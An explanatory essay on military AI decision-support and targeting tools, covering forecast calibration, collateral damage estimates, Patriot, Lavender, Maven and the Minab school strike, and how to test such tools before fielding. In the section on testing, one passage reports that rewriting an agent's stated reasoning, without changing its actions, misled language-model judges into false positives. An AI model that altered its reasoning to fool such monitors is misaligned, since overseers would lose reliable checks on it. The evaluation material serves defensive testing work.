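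Statements that officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could tell to some extent which statements were more likely to be true, but their poor calibration cancelled out the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They were even more overconfident when making forecasts than when estimating facts.

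This is a low standard for a tool to beat. A tool that displayed 50% beside every plan would have a better Brier score than the average official, but it would be useless for choosing between plans.

The officials answered the survey quickly, and people can do much better with more time and effort. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were, if anything, underconfident. The survey is probably a fair baseline for a battle manager with a few minutes to decide, but not for a planning staff with a week.

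Friedman also found that officials were biased towards believing whatever a question proposed. He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. Someone who asks a staff how likely a plan is to succeed may get an inflated answer for the same reason. Asking half the staff how likely the plan is to fail would reveal the inflation, and a tool could display both chances side by side.

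### Ranges and training

Two remedies for misused forecasts are to display a range instead of a single figure and to train users on a tool's known errors.

The case for ranges rests mostly on reasoning. Friedman and colleagues compared single figures with words, so their finding that numbers made some officials want more information supports ranges only indirectly. A range helps most when the commander still has time to gather information. If a plan's chance of success is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, its average chance is 60%. For a commander who has to act at once and cares only about success, it is as good as a plan with a known 60% chance. A commander with an hour to spare, however, may have reason to send a drone to find out which figure applies.

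A badly made range could do more harm than a single figure. If a tool displayed "90.6% to 91.8%" to cover only the random error in its simulation, most readers would assume the tool could not be wrong by more than that. A range that also covers the model's assumptions reflects the uncertainty better, but Friedman's results suggest that officers will make it too narrow if they set it by hand. For quantities such as losses or arrival times, developers can check whether 80% ranges contain the actual result about 80% of the time.

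Words can also show uncertainty. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood evidence-based scales of probability words better than the scales used by US and British intelligence bodies. A tool could print a word from such a scale beside its numerical forecast.

The evidence for training is stronger, though it concerns a slightly different problem. Friedman showed a random selection of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the gain came from making less extreme estimates. That is a good result for reading that took two minutes on average, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. They also took the survey straight after reading, so the result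 doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

They learned about their own errors rather than a machine's, which matters because a general warning that the tool makes mistakes could leave the officer in the first example worse off. If the officer responded by rejecting the tool's advice in a random half of their disagreements, the number of right decisions would fall from 80 to 75. A warning about when the tool fails is more useful. After the second Air Force trial, for instance, instructors could have told crews that some tools chose sensors unsuited to the weather. Crews could then have checked every plan for that mistake and spent less time on the fuel figures.

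Such training covers only known errors, and a software update can make it out of date. On-screen explanations could help with new errors, as the Israeli experiment suggests. But Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users check the advice themselves.

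Training on specific errors is the more promising remedy, because it can improve people's judgement of when to follow the tool. Ranges are easy to add, but they need to include uncertainty about the model. A headquarters could also have officers write down their own estimate before they see the tool's, as in the aircraft experiment. It could then compare the two and show each officer in which kinds of cases the tool had been more accurate.

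## What is known from systems used in war

Users in war face danger and an enemy who hides, both of which were absent from the experiments on users, but war makes a poor experiment. Armed forces keep their tools' recommendations secret and investigate few outcomes, mostly those that went visibly wrong. An inquiry into a disaster can show how a tool failed but not how often it fails, because nobody counts the similar cases that went well. Rejected options leave no outcomes to check, so if a commander cancels every strike with a forecast of more than ten civilian deaths, nobody learns whether those forecasts were right.

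Sometimes it is unclear whether forces used an AI tool at all. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

### Collateral damage estimates

Armed forces were forecasting the results of air strikes long before they bought AI tools. A collateral damage estimate states how many civilians a planned strike is likely to kill or injure. The US method appears in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and has five levels of increasing detail. Planners first confirm what the target is and check it against a list of protected sites. They then draw a hazard area around the aim point, with a radius that depends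 on the weapon's accuracy, blast and fragments. If no civilian building lies inside, they can stop. Otherwise they look for a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack that would shrink the area. If a civilian building still lies inside, they estimate casualties, roughly as follows:

casualties = floor area affected × people per unit of floor area × share of them killed or injured

As an invented example, suppose the hazard area covers 400 square metres of a block of flats, with four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day. If half the people there are counted as casualties, the estimate is eight casualties at night and two by day. If the estimate exceeds the operation's limit, a more senior commander has to approve the strike.

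Planners can produce this figure without knowing who is in the building, because the density comes from a table. According to the instruction, the method does not predict the actual outcome of an attack. Most importantly, the estimate depends on planners having identified the target correctly. Suppose a military bombs 100 houses, each with an estimate of zero civilian casualties, but five are family homes with six civilians in each. The strikes may kill 30 civilians when the estimates total zero, even if the planners calculated every blast radius correctly.

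Official figures suggest that incorrect target identification is the main weakness of collateral damage estimates. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* (McNeal, 2011) cites US military data in which fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations harmed civilians. Failure to identify the target correctly caused 70% of the cases where harm occurred, and weapon malfunctions caused 22%. In the other 8%, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm, and only in these cases could the estimate have predicted it.

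For *The Uncounted*, an investigation in the *New York Times Magazine*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq to check the official record of civilian deaths. The US-led coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. To calculate their own rate, Khan and Gopal tried to find every strike in three areas that Islamic State had held, and identified 103. They interviewed witnesses and local officials, looked for bomb fragments, compared satellite images and asked the coalition to check its logs. They found that one in five of these strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate. In about half of those cases, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

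The gap is too large to be due to chance. At the official rate, fewer than one of the 103 strikes would be expected to have killed civilians, but Khan and Gopal found about 20 that did. The choice of areas may have raised their figure more, because all three were built-up, while many of the coalition's other strikes hit vehicles and fighting positions in open country. Even if strikes elsewhere never killed a civilian, though, the official rate would be right only if places like these accounted for about 3% of all strikes, which is hard to believe of a campaign that included the battle for Mosul. Witnesses may also have described some fighters as civilians or blamed the coalition for Iraqi strikes, but correcting such errors could lower the figure of one in five considerably and still leave it many times higher than the official one.

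The two rates also measure different things. The coalition counted only the cases it had confirmed, and its investigators rarely visited the sites, so its rate is a minimum. In 2021 Khan published Pentagon assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. The Pentagon listed misidentification as a cause in only 4% of cases. At the sites the *New York Times* visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The official records are therefore a poor substitute for ground truth when training or scoring a casualty forecast.

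### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

The Patriot air-defence system classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and course, and it can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British inquiry, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The inquiry concluded that the software's criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could not easily check with anyone else because their communications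 equipment had not yet arrived.

US units then kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself, as Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None*. This precaution depended on everyone remembering that a battery in automatic mode could fire once its launchers were ready. On 2 April, the system showed a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18.

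The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in its 2005 report *Patriot System Performance*. It found that the transponder system had performed poorly, that air-defence units did not share a good enough picture of the sky, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. Its designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

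That ratio affects how many of a system's alarms are correct. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. On a test range with equal numbers of each, almost every alarm would be correct. Over Iraq, the same system would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct. A reported accuracy is therefore incomplete without the mix of cases used to measure it.

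The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. The training proved difficult to change. Hawley, a psychologist who had studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews still needed much better preparation for supervising an automatic system.

After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, investigators mostly faulted the crew's reading of the data. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data played a major part. A more accurate radar would not have prevented this, though a clearer display might have. The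 investigators could separate the crew's errors from the system's because Aegis had recorded its data on tape.

### Lavender in Gaza

No comparable record is public for Lavender, an Israeli system that Abraham (2024) described in the *+972* magazine article *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the program was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

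If the 90% was right for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The staff could not ask the people concerned, so they presumably checked the names against other intelligence. If so, the result measured agreement with analysts rather than accuracy. This matters more than the size of the sample, since the random error for 300 names is only about 3 percentage points either way.

The 90% figure also applied only to the list at the time the staff checked it. The officers told Abraham that the threshold for marking someone changed during the war. If the first 20,000 names were 90% correct and a lower threshold then added 17,000 that were 60% correct, the accuracy of the whole list would fall to 76%, but people would still be quoting 90%. Even when a name was correct, the army had to know where the person was. It used other software to track when people went home, and the officers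 said the army sometimes bombed a house when the intended target was not there.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Both sides accept that a system combined information about individuals but disagree about whether officers treated its output as a list of targets. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but outsiders can't confirm the 90% figure without the army's records.

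### Maven and the Army's agreement goal

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. Shabibi also argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. A rise in civilian deaths after Maven was introduced would not show that it caused the rise, because the fighting may also have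 changed.

The best-known accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's rate was about 60% and could fall to 30% or less in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) still cited roughly 60%, but the software has changed a great deal, so the old figure is a weak guide to the current system. Like the 90% in the Chinese trial, it also doesn't show how many false alarms came with the correct detections.

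By 2026 the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, did much more than recognise objects. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He says it merges satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munitions. This makes it the kind of decision-support tool that the Air Force tested in its trials. Stanley claims that the system improves speed and convenience, for example by replacing eight or nine separate systems, but he does not say how often its courses of action worked.

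The US Army has set a goal for how often another tool, which it built itself, should agree with human analysts. According to Dagens, a news site that summarised a briefing by Colonel Jeff Pickler, the goal is agreement on as much as 90% to 95% of a large set of targets. Pickler spoke to reporters after soldiers tried out the tool at Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe, and said that a war there might require the Army to process upwards of 1,500 targets a day.

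As with the missile labels in the first section, agreement between the analysts and the AI does not show that either is right. Suppose both judge whether each target is military, the analysts are right 90% of the time, and the AI agrees with them 95% of the time. The AI could be right in anywhere from 85% to 95% of cases, depending on who is right when they disagree. Both would be wrong together in at least 5% of cases, or 75 of 1,500 targets a day, and comparing their answers would not reveal these errors.

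Agreement can also rise without any improvement in the software. If analysts see the AI's answer first, automation bias may lead them to accept it without checking. The Army could avoid this by having analysts record their own answers before seeing the AI's. It could then send a sample of the targets on which analysts and the AI agreed to a separate team with fresh images.

### What AI did in the Iran campaign

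The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. According to Klare, commanders could use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

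Accounts differ on how much of this came from Claude, the Anthropic language model that Palantir had built into Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven to identify points of interest. These accounts may partly describe the same process in different words, since a "point of interest" becomes a target once an officer approves it. The differences still matter for responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published anything that would resolve them. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a US senator who had "no reason to believe" that AI was involved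 in targeting at all but wanted to know for certain. Cooper's and Stanley's own statements make it very likely that AI was involved.

The number of targets struck shows that the process was fast, but not how many of them were what the planners thought they were or whether destroying them had the expected effect. One of the targets struck on the first day was a school, although the White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets.

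### The school in Minab

Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images published by the Washington Post and reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances from 2015 or 2016 and a play area as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, but US records still listed the site as a military facility.

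The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report, so most of what is public comes from unnamed officials. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that an outside general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that in October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections. Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to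 replace that review.

The leaked accounts describe the same main failure. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database planners use to choose targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

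The military also had several chances to notice the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, all of whom remained highly confident that the site was military. CENTCOM had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN, the platform for developing targets displayed alerts that old intelligence needed to be verified again, but commanders ignored them for "expediency".

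This many reviews are a strong safeguard only if they are independent. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing a wrong entry. If they work from different evidence, one wrong entry in 32 gets past all five, but if they all consult the same outdated record, they tend to miss the same entries and as many as half get through. In that case, the reviewers' shared confidence about Minab shows little more than that they had read the same file. They also all agreed on a wrong answer, which a goal of 95% agreement would have counted as a success.

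Maven's role is less clear. Klare cites a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, again citing Bloomberg, investigators later found that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

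Palantir may be right about its formal responsibilities, but if the staff believed the software was checking the data and the company believed the staff were doing so, then nobody was checking it. That would be a failure in how people used the tool, even if the software worked as designed.

Several facts that would settle the matter are not public, including whether Maven put the school on the list or moved it up the ranking, or whether a planner chose it directly from the database. It is also not known what the reviewers saw on their screens, including whether they could see the age of the intelligence. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the software. The false entry was older than the war, so staff working by hand could have chosen the same building, but they would probably have approved fewer targets on the first day and might have spent longer on each. The officials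 Bloomberg interviewed attribute the hurry to the collapse of negotiations and the order for an overwhelming first assault. Software made it possible to carry out that order, so it contributed to the outcome even if it did not misidentify the school.

Some critics go further than this evidence allows. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia listed the Minab strike as an example of AI misuse in a letter of October 2026, together with a near-miss in which US forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. Lawfare published the opposite view, that the problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed way of selecting targets, not the use of AI. Lawfare's explanation fits the known facts about Minab better, but software can still make the problem worse, because a faster tool lets a flawed selection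 process produce more wrong targets in the same time.

The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. The tool can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information, which might have included the school's website. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so a person has to act on each flag. Before Minab, commanders had ignored the warnings they had. No published figures show how many wrong entries the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise.

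### The dispute over human control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has helped to prepare (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Earlier that year, Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House had warned that approving targets could become "a mere formality".

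The Pentagon says people remain in charge. In the spring, Hegseth told a Senate committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). After the changes to Maven, officials also stressed that it does not select or remove targets by itself.

Hegseth's statement and the witnesses' warning can both be true, since he was talking about who gives the final approval and they were talking about whether that person can still check what they approve. Whether the person can check depends largely on time. US planners reportedly had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. One commander working around the clock for three days would have had a little over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten commanders dividing the same work would have had about 43 minutes per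 target, enough to compare an old satellite image of Minab with a new one if someone had told them the old one was seven years out of date.

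## How to design a test before fielding

A commander who has four minutes for each target can't also work out how far to trust the software that proposed it, so testers have to establish that before the tool reaches a headquarters. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. Testers can't try every case, so they have to choose some and infer from those how the tool will perform in the rest.

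Medicine handles the same problem by testing in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, puts the stages in this order: tests on existing records, tests on data from other places and periods, use alongside doctors who don't see the output, a small trial with users, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. A military programme can follow much the same order. In its version of the third stage, called shadow running, the tool makes forecasts during real operations or exercises, but decision-makers don't see them. The pass marks in the table are invented examples for a tool that diverts aircraft when a base closes.

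| Stage | Purpose | Data | Example of a pass mark | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Fix what the tool must predict, how far ahead and in which conditions | Records of past diversions | Two officers working separately score the same 20 cases alike | The claim may omit something that matters |
| Test on past exercises | See whether the tool beats simpler methods | Whole exercises the developers have never seen | A better Brier score than every simple method | The opponents were playing, and the records may be tidier than live data |
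| Shadow running | See whether the tool works on live data | Forecasts logged before the outcome | 90% of landing times within five minutes | Rare events, and the effect on users |
| Stress tests | Find the conditions in which the tool fails | Recorded cases with damaged or false inputs | Stated confidence falls as far as accuracy does | Tricks the testers did not think of |
| Trials with users | See whether decisions improve | The same kinds of problem with and without the tool | More good decisions, and no more serious errors when the tool is wrong | Fear, exhaustion and months of habit |
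| Limited release | Keep the tool to tested conditions | Live forecasts and outcomes | Fewer than ten misses in each batch of 50 | Slow to reveal rare failures |

Whoever runs the programme should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may see a score of 86% and then decide that 85% is enough.

### Stating the claim

A test needs a claim that its results could refute. One such claim is that when a base closes and up to 12 aircraft have to divert within an hour, nine in ten will land within five minutes of the forecast time, by day or night, provided that no position report is more than two minutes old. An officer can check this by timing the landings, but no result could refute the statement that a tool is "accurate in contested environments". A claim about success also has to define what counts as success. Each time span needs a separate test, because a tool that forecasts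 well half an hour ahead may do badly six hours ahead.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* divides the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that the argument is the weak part when the system is an AI agent, which chooses its own sources and tools as it works. A developer can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The paper recommends limiting the claims to one role in one declared set of conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already limit their claims this way by listing the roads, weather and speeds each system is designed for.

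The paper expresses doubt that the method will transfer easily, since an enemy is trying to change the conditions. That is a good reason to include in the claim a sign that staff can use to tell when the conditions no longer hold. Software can check the age of a position report, for example, but nothing on a screen reliably shows that the enemy has recently changed its tactics.

### Past exercises and simple rivals

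Past exercises are the cheapest source of evidence. As with the historical battles, developers should withhold whole exercises from training rather than a random selection of moments from each. They should also give the tool only the information the staff had at the time, because exercise records often include positions that were corrected afterwards. Each withheld exercise can provide only one fair test. If developers try 20 versions of the software on it and keep the best, they have in effect trained on it.

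Experts take a long time to score thousands of plans, so developers may want a language model to judge them instead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* cites a study in which altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, increased such judges' false positives by up to 90%. Experts should therefore check a sample of the model's verdicts before anyone relies on the rest.

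A tool's score means little until it is compared with a simpler method's score on the same test. Suppose that 85 of 100 supply convoys arrive on time, and a tool that forecasts each one gets a Brier score of 0.120. That is far better than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time, but only about 6% better than the 0.128 for forecasting the historical average of 85% every time.

A plain scoring sheet might beat both. Suppose the sheet lists darkness, bad weather and a recent attack on the road as warning signs, and 66 of the 70 convoys with none of these signs arrive on time, compared with 19 of the other 30. A clerk who took those rates from earlier convoys and forecast 94% for the first group and 63% for the second would score 0.107. That is better than the software's score, and anyone could check the clerk's method.

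*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites research going back to 1954 which found that machine learning and actuarial models predict better than people do. Beating an experienced officer may therefore be the easier test, but it is still worth including because the tool would assist such officers. The officer has to write down probabilities, as the tool does, so that testers can score both the same way.

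### How many trials are enough

If 32 of 33 plans are viable, the rate is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 99.9%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If 291 of 300 plans are viable, the rate is still 97%, but the interval narrows to about 94% to 99%. A commander who requires a rate of at least 90% has good evidence of it only in the second case. The Air Force reported 97% for DASH-3 without giving the number of plans, so outsiders can't tell which case it resembles.

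The formula in most textbooks gives wrong answers for small tests. It takes the observed rate p and n trials and calculates

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 32 viable plans out of 33, this formula gives 91% to 103%. If all 33 had been viable, it would have given exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulated tests of language models that even with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or Wilson's 1927 interval, which gives about 85% to 99.5% for 32 of 33. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that Wilson's interval does well on yes-or-no results. Free software can calculate all of these intervals, so a vendor has no good reason to leave one out.

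A system that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/f, so after n clean trials the failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n. After 33 clean trials, it could be 9%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, a figure Kaur (2026) derives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* from a rule published in 1983.

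A test that allows no failures will often reject good tools, however. A tool that fails on average once in 200 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure requires 473 trials for the same assurance and raises that tool's chance of passing to only about 32%. Testers who don't want to reject good software have to plan for many more trials than the minimum.

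All these figures assume that the trials are independent. In DASH-2, the U.S. Air Force reported, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems. Treating 6,000 flawless solutions as separate trials would put the failure rate below 0.05%. But solutions to one problem share its map, its weather and its enemy, and tend to succeed or fail together. If m solutions share each problem, and ρ is the correlation between their results, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

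6,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 20 problems with 300 solutions each, and the correlation between solutions to the same problem is 0.3, the 6,000 solutions provide about as much information as 66 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 4.5%. If the solutions to each problem are either all right or all wrong, they provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Producing a million solutions to the same 20 problems would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 they could never provide more information than 67 independent ones.

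*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) measured this effect in ordinary tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. Allowing for the grouping made some standard errors more than three times as large, so those tests would have needed over nine times as many questions to be as precise as they had seemed. The paper recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions. For planning tools, the equivalent is to report the number of problems as well as the number of plans.

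An agent that keeps a memory carries information from each trial into the next, so testers have to restore the same starting memory before each one.

### Shadow running

A tool that has passed tests on old records may still fail on live data. This happened at a children's hospital in Toronto with a program that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that on images withheld from the original collection, the program ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the program's predictions for 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, and the doctors did not see those predictions. The figure dropped to 50%, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had set, the program flagged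 every kidney as obstructed.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had obstructions on the right side. Changing the model to account for these differences raised the figure to 57% at best. The file format caused most of the trouble. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the figure rose to about 85%. Because the team had found this fix by studying those 523 scans, they were no longer a fair test of the model. The team therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 further scans, where the figure was 91% or 92%.

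Military tools are at least as vulnerable to this kind of fault, especially if their developers tidied the data for earlier trials, as the best tool's developers did in DASH-3.

The hospital trial also shows how easily a test can measure a decision instead of an outcome. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation, so the program was partly predicting what surgeons would do. A test of a military tool that forecasts which positions will need reinforcements would have the same defect if developers scored the forecasts against where the commander sent reinforcements.

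During shadow running, the software should save each forecast with the time, the software version and the inputs, somewhere neither the developers nor the staff can alter it. It should save forecasts for all the plans it considered, since nobody knows yet which one the commander will choose. The work is manageable. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a hospital that stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and scored them monthly. Monthly scoring also shows whether a tool is getting worse.

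Shadow running is nearly worthless without a check against reality, yet that check is often missing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the program's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that such trials still have no formal guidelines, and one of the review's contributors wants them to become mandatory.

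### Plans nobody carried out

Even a perfect log records outcomes only for the plans that were chosen. Court records have the same gap. Software that advises judges on bail predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear or commit another crime, but only released defendants had the chance to do either. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

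A bad tool can look accurate if its predictions are checked only against the plans that officers carry out. Suppose a tool gives each of 200 plans an 80% chance of success. Officers reject 100 of them for reasons the tool has no data on, such as a bridge that a patrol found damaged. Of the 100 they carry out, 80 succeed, so the tool appears perfectly calibrated. But if only 40 of the rejected plans would have succeeded, the true rate for all 200 is 60%. Once officers have learned to trust the tool and stop rejecting plans, about 60% of similar plans will succeed, not the 80% it predicts.

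Acting on a forecast can also change the result. If a tool gives a 70% chance of an ambush on a road and the commander takes another road, no ambush happens and the forecast looks wrong. A forecast that a town will fall can look right only because the commander withdrew the garrison in response. Shadow running avoids both distortions because nobody acts on the forecasts, but the distortions return once the tool is fielded. To keep a clean sample after that, the headquarters could reasonably hide a random tenth of the forecasts for convoy timings, but hiding ambush warnings would be indefensible.

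The most practical remedy is to score predictions of outcomes that people observe often. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical software, suggests using silent trials to measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For the aircraft, these outcomes are landing times and fuel, and a busy air force can collect hundreds of readings in a week. The readings quickly reveal wrong wind data, bad unit conversions or stale positions. They do not show whether the escort will hold off an attack or whether the enemy will strike the second base. They also underrepresent the routes where a small error matters most, because planners avoid routes on which fuel would be tight.

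Testing detections takes more care, because the test must also cover sites the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 sites as enemy positions, and drones visit those 100 and confirm 90. The tool seems 90% accurate. But if there are another 60 positions among the 900 unflagged sites, it has found only 90 of 150, or 60%, and the test misses this because no drone visits those sites. Doctors call this verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of it back to 1983. To correct for it, testers can send some drones to unflagged sites chosen at random. A hundred such visits would find six or seven positions on average, enough to show that the tool is missing a lot.

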